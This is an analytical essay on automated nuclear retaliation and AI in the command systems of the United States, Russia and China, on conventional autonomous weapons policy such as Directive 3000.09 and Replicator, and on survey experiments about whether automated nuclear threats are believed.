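The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernizing American nuclear command and control would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The Space Force is developing replacements for the current infrared satellites, as well as new hardened communications satellites. The Air Force is replacing the aircraft that would serve as a flying command center for the president and the defense secretary if an attack destroyed the command centers on the ground.

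The Navy has a separate fleet of aircraft that relay orders to submarines. These planes can also launch land-based missiles if the ground control centers are gone, a job that Looking Glass had in the Cold War. The Navy's next relay aircraft will not have this role, so in December 2025 the Air Force announced a meeting with companies about a program called "Looking Glass-Next".

This is modest evidence against a secret American dead hand. If a machine could already order the missiles to launch after headquarters had been destroyed, there would be less reason to pay for a new aircraft to carry people who can give that order. The evidence is only modest because militaries like to have several backups, and a secret system would need a plausible cover in the public budget.

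Strategic Command has also described in general terms what it wants from artificial intelligence. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said in October 2024 that AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). In the same remarks he stressed that a human decision must be in the loop. By August 2026 Correll was in command, and GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes him as saying that the first nation to use AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control would have a "possibly existential advantage". He also wanted AI to strengthen deterrence and preserve human judgment.

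AI for sensing could mean software that picks a missile's track out of clutter, and AI for planning could mean software that matches available weapons to targets, a job that takes a staff a long time by hand. At present, a president who dislikes every prepared plan can ask for another only if there is time. Faster planning might widen the president's choice by making that request realistic within ten minutes.

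An algorithm could also narrow the choice without anybody noticing. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by its director Daryl Kimball, warns that algorithms may give commanders under pressure menus of options that leave out more creative solutions. If software ranks four kinds of strike and does not list "wait for confirmation", the president can still choose to wait, but has to think of it unaided.

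Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argues that the most consequential risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons. Much of that AI would be in conventional intelligence and command systems. A president could then act on false information even if everyone followed the rules on human control.

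This kind of AI adds very little to the credibility of a threat to retaliate. An adversary who knows that an American president reads summaries written by software has no particular reason to think the president is more willing to retaliate, but might expect a faster decision or a mistaken one.

### The American dead hand that nobody has built

American budgets, hearings and official statements show no program for automated retaliation. The closest thing to one in public is a proposal by two American nuclear specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. In August 2019 they argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need its own "dead hand", which would use AI to detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces. They worried mainly that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave any president too little time to decide.

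Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, said the following month that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause before adding AI. The government did not publicly take up the idea.

### Russia's briefcases and its automated warning

Russia divides authority over the release of its weapons among more people. Ryabikhin describes an automated command system called Kazbek, whose portable terminals are the Russian "nuclear briefcases". The president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one. Command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces accept permission to use nuclear weapons when they receive codes from at least two of the three.

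Russia's official doctrine gives the decision to the president, but a rule of two out of three might let the other two act without him, or prevent him from acting alone. There may be further unpublished safeguards, but in either case the codes come from people.

At the warning stage, by contrast, the Soviet designers of the early warning system wanted as much automation as possible. They originally planned to give their satellite network a second, visual channel so that an operator could evaluate the situation, but they later eliminated it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be affected by emotion.

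The system raises the threat level automatically. An operator reports over a separate channel that the warning has gone out, and can argue that it is an error and should go no further. Ryabikhin says that operators rarely need to decide anything, but that the process would be impossible without them. He argues, with good reason, for keeping operators because algorithms depend on models of what an enemy might do, and nobody can write every natural event, accident or provocation into them in advance.

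In the Russian system, as Ryabikhin describes it, a human operator at the warning stage is closer to being on the loop than in it, because the machine sends its alarm up the chain of command unless somebody objects. The alarm doesn't launch anything, but the leaders who receive it have very little time to find out whether the operator's doubts were justified.

Russian planners have also reduced the number of people who handle a launch order once the decision is made. The newest version of the command system is meant to send orders directly to missile launchers and to retarget some missiles in flight. Calling this "automatic" can mislead here too, because a person in Moscow can still make the decision to launch even if no local crew is involved.

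### When Russia says it would launch

On 19 November 2024 Vladimir Putin approved a new version of Russia's *Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence*, the public document that sets out when Russia might use nuclear weapons. It lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible:

- reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or an ally;
- an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction on Russia, its allies, or Russian forces abroad;
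- enemy action against critical state or military sites that would disrupt a nuclear response;
- a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus that critically threatens their sovereignty or territorial integrity;
- reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have taken off in large numbers and crossed Russia's border.

The first condition allows launch on warning and was already among the four in the 2020 version. The third covers attempts to cut off or disable the nuclear forces, which is the situation Perimeter exists for. The fourth lowers the threshold, which used to be a threat to the state's existence, and the last is new.

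None of the five conditions makes nuclear use automatic. The document describes when nuclear use is possible and leaves the decision to the president, whereas North Korea's law says that a strike "shall" follow. Russia's behavior supports this reading. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian early warning radar at Armavir, arguably the kind of site the third condition covers. Since the new version took effect, Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones across the border in single nights and, in June 2025, attacked Russian strategic bombers on their airfields. Russia did not respond to any of these attacks with nuclear weapons, though a machine that applied the conditions literally might have.

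Russia's nuclear doctrine aims to make a potential adversary understand that retaliation is inevitable. But it ties this aim to Russia's nuclear forces as a whole, not to any automatic system. Its principles also include unpredictability about the scale, time and place of nuclear use, and an attacker who knew exactly what would trigger an automatic system could predict at least the time.

Putin has come closer to describing an automatic response. In Bishkek in December 2022, he told reporters that once the early warning system receives the signal of a missile attack, hundreds of Russian missiles take off and nobody can stop them. Taken literally, this means that the warning itself triggers the launch, but he was probably leaving out the step in which he decides. In 2018 he had explained the same posture by saying that Russia launches only after it is certain that an attack on its territory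 is under way, and a person has to make that judgment. Launched missiles indeed cannot be recalled, but that is true of every country's ballistic missiles.

Still, the person with the authority to launch stressed publicly that there would be no way back. This is better evidence than Medvedev's joke about the Dead Hand that Russia wants to seem committed. It does not show that Russia has removed the human decision.

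### Is Perimeter still on duty?

The best official confirmation of Russia's Perimeter system still comes from Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, who spoke to a Russian newspaper in December 2011. He said the system was meant to get an order to launchers when the normal links could not.

Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same force, went a little further in November 2018. He told the Russian weekly *Zvezda* that Perimeter worked and had even been improved, but that it was not enough. By the time it came into action, Russia could launch only what had survived the first strike, and he expected that to be little. He had a reason to sound worried, because he was discussing American medium-range missiles that might return to Europe after Washington left the treaty banning them. Still, stressing the system's weakness is an odd way to make a threat of retaliation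 more credible.

Yesin did not say what had been improved. He could have meant better radios, new command rockets or a fully automatic trigger. In a comment under Ryabikhin's paper, a reader who had worked with Valery Yarynich quotes a passage from Yarynich's 2003 book. The passage confirms that the bunker's crew had to prepare the launch order. According to the same passage, the system returns to its initial state if the sensors report no nuclear explosions within a certain time.

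Because of that last detail, the system is supposed to stand down if Moscow activates Perimeter after a false alarm and then loses its communications for some ordinary reason. This default is sensible for a system that has to avoid accidents, but someone trying to commit the leadership to retaliation would not choose it. The passage describes the system as Yarynich knew it, however, and nobody outside the Russian command can be sure that it still works this way.

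Russia has also invested in keeping its leaders able to decide whether to retaliate. Putin said in November 2020 that a new hardened command post for the nuclear forces was almost finished. Like the American aircraft, the command post suggests that the government expects to need human decision-makers, though it may also have an automatic backup.

### Why Poseidon is a different kind of automation

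Poseidon is a very large, nuclear-powered Russian torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Putin presented it in March 2018 with several other new weapons, as an answer to American missile defenses. In October 2025 he announced a test in which a submarine had released one and the torpedo's reactor had then started.

People often call the Poseidon torpedo autonomous, and it presumably has to steer, avoid obstacles and find its target without help, since radio signals hardly penetrate seawater. But it does all this only after somebody has decided to use it. A submarine's crew releases the torpedo on orders, just as a missile crew launches a missile on orders. An ordinary ballistic missile also guides itself to its target after launch, and this kind of autonomy does not automate the decision to retaliate.

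Poseidon is much slower. At 100 kilometers an hour, it would take 70 hours to travel 7,000 kilometers, and a war could end in that time. If Moscow had no reliable way to reach the torpedo, it could not call off the strike. That would be a commitment of a sort, but it would result from the difficulty of communicating through seawater, and only after a leader had ordered the attack.

Russia could automate retaliation by stationing such a vehicle near an enemy coast before a war and programming it to detonate without a further human order if, for example, it lost contact with Moscow and detected nuclear explosions. Nothing public suggests that Russia has done this. A nuclear-armed torpedo programmed this way would alarm Russia as well as its enemies, because a broken transmitter might lead it to detonate by mistake.

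As described, Poseidon addresses doubts about Russia's ability to retaliate. If an American president believed that missile defenses could stop most of a weakened Russian response, a weapon that travels underneath those defenses would help correct that belief. It would not give the president new evidence about whether Putin would order retaliation.

### China's traditional posture

China has promised since its first nuclear test, in October 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it backed this promise with a small force at low readiness, keeping most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. It expected to absorb a nuclear attack before responding, perhaps days later. Such a force gives leaders plenty of time to think, but it deters an attacker only if the attacker believes that enough missiles, and somebody to order their launch, would survive.

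Control of China's nuclear forces is highly centralized. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, commands them directly, and Xi Jinping chairs it. According to China's 2008 defense white paper, the missile force goes on alert if the country comes under nuclear threat, and strikes back after a nuclear attack, on the commission's orders. China is not known to have predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons, as the United States did in the 1950s. It is also not publicly known who would give the order if the whole commission were dead.

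Xi may have personal reasons to keep it that way. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, lists widespread removals of generals and admirals among the disclosures in the Pentagon's annual report on China's military, dated 23 December 2025. A leader who keeps dismissing his commanders is unlikely to give them launch authority in advance. A machine might appeal to him more for the same reason, but he would have to trust the people who build and maintain it.

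### China's move toward launch on warning

The Pentagon believes that China is moving toward a posture called early warning counterstrike, in which it would retaliate on warning of an attack instead of waiting to be hit. The Pentagon's report, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, says that China "probably made progress" toward this in 2024 and calls the capability similar to launch on warning.

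China needs satellites that can detect a launch and missiles that are ready to fire. Its satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command center in three to four minutes, according to Pentagon figures in The Washington Times (2025). The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) repeats the Pentagon's assessment that China has likely loaded more than 100 silos, at three new silo fields, with solid-fuel missiles of the DF-31 class. Unlike liquid-fueled missiles, these don't need time for fueling before launch. In December 2024 China also fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could launch many silo-based missiles rapidly.

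The Pentagon infers that the loaded missiles are "very likely" intended for early warning counterstrike. This is a reasonable guess, because an enemy can see fixed silos from space, which makes the missiles in them vulnerable to a first strike. The number of loaded silos is also uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists, an American research group that monitors the silo fields in commercial satellite images, had not found enough evidence to confirm the Pentagon's figure.

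China's overall buildup is easier to confirm. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production, and the Pentagon expects over 1,000 by 2030. Many in Washington see this as a sprint toward parity with the United States. Drawing on Chinese sources, *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) instead finds that the size and shape of the force have followed the leaders' judgment about who their main adversary is. They built the force of the 1980s to counter the Soviet Union, and now they need one that can survive a US attack.

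If Zhang is right, Chinese leaders worry that an American first strike and missile defenses might leave them with too little to retaliate with. Launching on warning, more mobile missiles and better submarines would each address this, but a machine that retaliated even if Xi hesitated would not.

### How much time launch on warning leaves

Suppose that an American missile takes 30 minutes to reach a Chinese silo and that an alert reaches the command center after 4. Suppose also that officers need 8 minutes to check the warning and bring Xi into a conference, and that sending the order and launching the missiles takes another 5. That leaves him 13 minutes. (The last two figures are guesses, since China publishes nothing about them.)

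The old posture allowed days, but thirteen minutes leaves no time for long consultation or for asking Washington for an explanation, and perhaps none for a second opinion on the data. The missiles still need the leader's order, though, and he can decide to accept the loss of the silos and retaliate later with mobile missiles. He is under more pressure not to wait if most of his force is in silos than if most of it is hidden and likely to survive.

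A submarine-launched missile that arrives in 15 minutes would leave Xi no time to decide, because the warning, the checks and the launch procedure alone take 17 minutes. China would have to make some step faster, accept that it may lose the silos, or let a person or an automated system launch without waiting for him.

If AI could cut the checking from 8 minutes to 3, Xi would have 3 minutes to decide about the submarine missile and 18 about the one from American territory. Automating the warning can therefore protect human deliberation as well as undermine it. But the software would have gained those five minutes by skipping or speeding up checks that might reveal a false alarm, so the report Xi received would be less reliable.

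China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a study from the Chinese military's main research academy, argued that China could keep this promise and still launch once it had confirmed that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way. But if the alarm were false, China would break its promise and start a nuclear war while believing that it was retaliating.

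### What Chinese military writers say about AI

Chinese military writers publish a great deal about AI. They expect a shift to what they call "intelligentized" warfare, in which software helps commanders collect information and decide faster than the enemy. But in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare and found that some defense experts thought technical problems could keep China from using AI well.

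Little of this public literature is specifically about nuclear command, so it is weak evidence about what the missile force is doing. The 2013 study heavily emphasized strict central control of nuclear weapons, and a force whose first concern is that nobody fires without orders from the top would have to go against much of its own doctrine to let a program fire them. Automation is more plausible in early warning and communications, where China is behind the United States and Russia and is spending money to catch up. The Arms Control Association says that the militaries of all three countries are racing to add AI to their conventional and nuclear command systems to process more information more quickly.

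### What open sources cannot show

| Step | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking an attack | Semi-automated, with two independent kinds of sensor | Highly automated; operators can dispute an alarm | New satellites and radars; degree of automation unknown |
| Deciding to retaliate | The president | The president, with codes from two of three briefcases | The Central Military Commission, under Xi |
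| Launching | Crews, on the ground, at sea or in the air | Crews, or directly from higher command | On the commission's orders; details unknown |
| If the leaders are dead or cut off | Successors to the president; airborne command posts | Perimeter's officers, if the leadership has activated it | Not public |
| Main reason given or implied | Surviving a first strike; speed | Retaliation even after a first strike | Surviving an American first strike |

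Open sources are poorest for the table row on dead leaders, which matters most for automated retaliation. Satellites cannot photograph a standing order or a line of code that determines what happens after six hours without contact. Outsiders have trouble assessing even large objects in a desert, as shown by their disagreement over whether China has loaded 100 silos.

Washington and Moscow kept their Cold War arrangements secret for many years. Any of the three governments could probably do the same today if it had an automatic system and wanted to hide it.

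The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on the day of the Shenzhen summit, says it is unclear whether Washington and Beijing have taken any steps in line with their 2024 statement on human control. There are no inspections of command software, and governments seem unlikely to agree to them because the same access would show an enemy how to disable the system.

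## Conventional autonomous weapons and the reasons governments give for them

Machines already choose and attack targets in conventional war, and governments discuss these weapons more openly than their nuclear forces. The reasons they give are mostly practical. A gun on a warship fires automatically because an incoming missile leaves the crew only seconds to react, and a drone that picks its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio. Officials also say that such weapons deter attacks, but they usually mean that an attack would fail. They do not argue that the response is more believable because nobody can call it off.

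### Denial and tied hands

Deterrence by denial means persuading an attacker that the attack will not succeed. Suppose a successful landing on an island is worth 10 to the attacker and a failed one is worth −10. With a 70% chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the defender's weapons cut that chance to 30%, the attempt is worth −4, and the attacker is better off not attacking.

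Tying one's hands is useful for deterrence when the defender might prefer not to carry out the threatened response. Deterrence by denial, which threatens to defeat the attack itself, rarely has this problem because a crew about to be hit has every reason to shoot.

The two reasons can overlap. A captain may hesitate to fire at an aircraft that could be an airliner, and an enemy could exploit that hesitation, which an automatic defense removes. But a government that automated to prevent such exploitation would want enemies to know that the crew couldn't switch the system off, and crews can switch off all the main automatic defenses.

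### Ship and air defenses

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980. Once the crew sets it to automatic, it searches for approaching objects, uses their speed and course to determine whether they are threats, fires, and corrects its aim. The crew can stop it or choose a mode in which it waits for approval.

Phalanx is automated for speed. It is effective only within about 1.5 kilometers, and a missile flying at 300 meters a second covers that distance in five seconds. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile from Yemen's Houthi movement when it was about a mile away.

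Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a much larger area. Officers enter rules in advance specifying which aircraft or missiles it should engage. In its most automatic mode, it fires at anything that matches the rules unless the crew breaks the firing circuit. In that mode, the officers decide on a class of targets, and the system applies their decision to each one.

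Crews can also leave an automatic defense off. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its automatic Phalanx gun was on standby. An enemy cannot tell from outside the ship which mode the gun is in, so the gun's presence is weak evidence that anyone has given up control.

Patriot air defense batteries showed the opposite danger in Iraq in 2003, when they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. The board wanted operators to have more control. Like the Soviet officers who rejected an automatic Perimeter, it considered it a defect for a machine to be hard to stop.

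The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, states the reason for such defenses. It exempts some supervised systems from its strictest review if they protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast, or with too many weapons at once, for people to handle each one. The exempted systems may target only equipment, such as missiles, and an operator must be able to intervene.

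Golden Dome would extend this logic to the whole United States. Donald Trump ordered the missile shield in January 2025, and the plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. A long-range missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes. If the burn lasts three minutes, satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track the missile, and an interceptor needs two minutes to reach it, 15 seconds are left for a decision.

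At that speed, software would have to do nearly everything, perhaps including deciding whether to fire. Trump's order doesn't specify who could stop the software. The order's stated purposes are to deter and defend against attacks on the American homeland, and to guarantee the country's ability to strike back. The first is largely denial and the second is assured retaliation. Neither requires the United States to give up a choice.

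The order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch. Automating that part would be much more dangerous, because a machine would attack another country's territory based on a prediction. An interceptor that mistakenly fired at a space rocket could cause a serious crisis, but it would not have started a nuclear strike.

### Sentry guns in South Korea and Israel

A sentry gun on a disputed border could come closer to tying a government's hands. If it shot anyone who crossed a line, with no operator and a large sign announcing the rule, it would be a small version of Kahn's doomsday machine.

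In 2006, the South Korean arms maker Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a gun for use near the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. Its cameras detect and track people, and it can prompt them for a password. Press reports described an automatic firing mode, but the manufacturer maintained that a person had to approve each shot. Officials justified the gun as a response to manpower problems, since soldiers get tired guarding a long border and South Korea has fewer young men to conscript.

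Israel began installing remote-controlled machine guns along the Gaza fence around 2008. Sensors find a possible target, and an operator in a control room decides whether to fire. The system protects soldiers from ambush and lets a few people watch a long stretch of fence.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to disable cameras and gun towers before its fighters broke through the border fence. Hamas attacked the operators' ability to shoot, so its plan didn't depend on doubting their willingness. Making the guns fully automatic might have helped if the communications alone had failed, but not where the guns themselves were destroyed.

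Landmines, an older weapon, come closer to tying a government's hands than either border gun does. A mine explodes without anyone's approval, armies often mark minefields so that people stay out, and clearing a minefield takes a long time. But armies mainly lay mines to block or slow an enemy, which is again a form of denial. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines.

### Massed drones and Taiwan

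In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, then commander of American forces in the Pacific, described a plan to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Large numbers of drones in the air, on the water and below it would delay the Chinese fleet for about a month while other American forces arrived. The threat of delay is a form of deterrence by denial, because it would lead Chinese planners to expect a longer landing with heavier losses and might convince them that it would fail.

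Paparo called the weapons classified, so it is unclear which of the drones' decisions would be automated. Existing drones vary widely in their autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, an American drone that can recognize and track targets and carry out an entire mission. An operator still decides whether it attacks, according to a 2023 interview with the chief executive of Anduril, its maker.

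The V2U, which Russia has used since February 2025, is at the other end. Ukrainian intelligence says it can choose and attack targets without an operator, even where radio control is impossible. If that is correct, nobody can stop a V2U once it has lost its link. But as with the Poseidon torpedo, somebody has already decided to attack, so the enemy learns nothing new about whether Russia would go to war.

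The Altius also shows why drones are a poor way to signal commitment. The requirement for human approval is partly a matter of policy, so a commander could presumably remove or restore it without an enemy seeing any change.

For Taiwan, the main doubt about American credibility is whether a president would fight China at all. Stockpiling drones doesn't resolve that doubt, because the president still has to order their use. To tie the president's hands, the United States would station the drones in the strait and program them to attack, without waiting for approval from Washington, any invasion fleet that crossed a set line. Paparo's public description doesn't include anything like this. Such a system could start a war by mistake, for example if a Chinese exercise crossed the line.

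### What became of Replicator

Replicator was the Pentagon's program for supplying such drones quickly. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, announced it in August 2023 and promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She presented it as an answer to China's advantage in ships, missiles and people, and said she wanted Chinese leaders to consider the risks of aggression every day and conclude that "today is not the day". This official argument about deterrence relies on the number of weapons and the losses they could inflict.

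Bajak (2023) reported early on, in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, that the program presented "immense technological and personnel challenges". By August 2025 the program had delivered hundreds of systems rather than thousands, and the Pentagon moved its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

More reorganization followed in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a post to manage offensive and defensive unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced a new military command for them, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, attributes the decision to a purchasing system that can't keep up with the technology.

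*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission from a memo of 30 November. The command is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and sustain combat power while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do, for example by sending a $20,000 drone that only a $1 million missile can reliably stop. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission concerns price and quantity and does not mention removing anyone's power to stop an attack.

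### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sorts weapons by what the operator does. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, although according to Lawfare, many people, including some in the Pentagon, have believed that it prohibits certain weapons.

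| Category | Operator's role | Example | Extra senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets | Altius, as its maker described it | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can stop the weapon, which otherwise selects and attacks targets itself | Phalanx in automatic mode | Not for certain defenses against equipment; otherwise usually yes |
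| Autonomous without supervision | None needed after activation | Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts enemy radars | Yes, if the weapon is lethal |

The senior review requires two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group to approve it before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

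Several rules discourage making weapons hard to recall. Trained operators must have clear procedures for deactivating the system. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A lawyer might stretch this second rule to permit an irrevocable response that the commander wanted, but the requirement for deactivation procedures would still be an obstacle.

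The word "appropriate" is vague, and American diplomats defended that vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right amount of human judgment depends on the situation, according to Just Security. Just Security interprets the directive as not currently authorizing any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. No reports contradict this, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it. It has also said little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

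In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the January 2023 text remains the best public guide. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of military AI and a lasting lead over rivals. It also requires the systems to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor them and take corrective action. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a machine that is valuable because no one can stop it.

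Congress may write similar requirements into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defense bill would require operator supervision and a way to intervene in or terminate an attack. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee largely supports lethal autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

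However, a revised American targeting doctrine reportedly considers a later shift to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control, though for now it keeps the rule that humans initiate them. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reports this and adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI might even require full autonomy. It is a Russian state media summary of Western press reports, so its wording may be unreliable. If the summary is roughly right, the Pentagon's reason for giving up more control is again the need to keep pace.

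### Russia, China and the Geneva decision

Russia maintains that the existing laws of war govern autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. This position would allow any autonomous weapon that a commander can use lawfully. The laws of war restrict attacks on civilians and excessive harm to them, but contain no general rule that someone must be able to call off a response.

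China supports a ban on a narrow class of weapons. In papers submitted to the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, it listed five characteristics of these weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The list is usually read as banning only weapons that have all five. On that reading, a drone with an off switch would be acceptable, and so might an unstoppable one that could tell soldiers from civilians and did not keep learning.

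The third characteristic China objects to, that nobody can stop the weapon, is close to the sign that a state has made recall hard. The objection is mild evidence that China doesn't see irrevocable weapons as a respectable way to deter, though a government could condemn such weapons in public and still build them.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 its review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), governments will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument will be legally binding.

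Most participating governments thought the existing law inadequate, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia repeated that existing law was enough and raised procedural objections. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", but Ziegler (2026) was less positive in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Drafting is more than the talks had managed in over ten years, so the ambassador has a point. But Russia and the United States can still block a binding text in 2028, because the consensus rule will still apply.

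A government that secretly wanted irrevocable weapons for deterrence would also oppose a binding treaty, so the American and Russian objections don't rule out that motive. A simpler explanation is that both countries are buying autonomous weapons and don't want outsiders to restrict how they use them.

### Can cheap forces make threats more believable?

The American political scientist Amy Zegart has made the strongest case that unmanned weapons make threats more credible. In *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2018), she challenges the usual view that a threat must involve sacrifice to be convincing. Armed drones put no pilots at risk and can sustain a long campaign, so a government has less reason to back down. Her survey of foreign military officers gave the idea some support.

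Suppose a leader values punishing an attack at 10. If using piloted aircraft would lead to lost crews and public anger, and the leader rates that harm at 15, carrying out the threat leaves the leader 5 worse off, and the adversary can see this. If drones reduce the harm to 4, the leader gains 6 by following through. The threat is then believable even though the leader could cancel it at any moment.

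In Zegart's argument, drones make it easier to carry out a threat rather than harder to back down, so the argument doesn't depend on delegating the decision. Human pilots on the ground flew the armed drones of the time, and people decided when to fire. Software that selects targets might make carrying out a threat easier still, since one operator could then handle many drones, but the leader would still choose whether to attack.

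Golden Dome could affect credibility in the same way. If it protected American cities, a president would risk less by defending an ally, and Schelling's skeptical Frenchmen would have less reason to doubt that the United States would do so. But the protection would have to be nearly complete, because the doubt would return if even a few nuclear warheads could get through.

Weapons that put fewer lives at risk also do less to make a threat credible if most of the losses would come later in the war. An American drone strike on a Chinese fleet might kill no Americans on the first day, but China could respond by attacking American bases. The president would have to consider those later losses whether drones or pilots flew the first mission.

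Losing a drone puts less pressure on a government to retaliate than losing a crew does. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off. He said the strike might kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Likewise, if machines had garrisoned West Berlin during the Cold War instead of American troops, the United States would have found it easier to stay out of the fighting if the city was attacked.

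## Experiments on whether automated threats are believed

Automating a nuclear threat makes it more believable to the British public but apparently not to British members of Parliament (MPs), according to three surveys in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). The MPs were still somewhat less willing to defy an automated threat than an ordinary one. No state is known to have used an automated nuclear system to pressure another, so researchers rely on surveys about hypothetical cases and on wargames, in which people play the governments involved.

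### The Estonia scenario

The surveys asked people to imagine the year 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. To measure the threat's credibility, Schwartz and Horowitz asked respondents to estimate the chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked anyway. To measure its effectiveness, they asked whether Britain should join such an attack, with lower support indicating a more effective threat.

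The warning came in three versions.

| Version | What Putin says | Who decides on a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | NATO must not attack; Russian radars and satellites could detect it | Not mentioned |
| Explicit | At the first sign of an attack, Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe | Putin |
| Automated | The same, but the response will be completely automatic | AI systems connected to Russia's early-warning sensors |

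In both the explicit and the automated versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the launch system is on.

Putin's threat is meant to protect conquered territory, and the machine would use nuclear weapons first, in response to a conventional attack. The results are therefore less relevant to a machine that retaliates for a nuclear strike on its own country, since few people doubt that threat to begin with.

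### Comparing groups and comparing answers

Researchers can show different versions to different people and compare the groups' averages (a between-subject comparison), or show each person both versions and measure how their answer changes (a within-subject comparison).

Suppose a worried respondent puts the chance of a nuclear strike at 70% with Putin in charge and 75% with a machine in charge, while a skeptical one says 10% and 15%. Automation raises both estimates by five points. But a researcher who showed each of them only one version could find that automation raised the estimate by 65 points or lowered it by 55, depending on who saw which version. Large groups even out such differences between people. Within-subject comparisons, in which each person sees both versions, avoid the problem and need fewer respondents, but people may guess what the researchers hope to find or repeat their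 first answer to seem consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little sign of the guessing problem, and repeating the first answer would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

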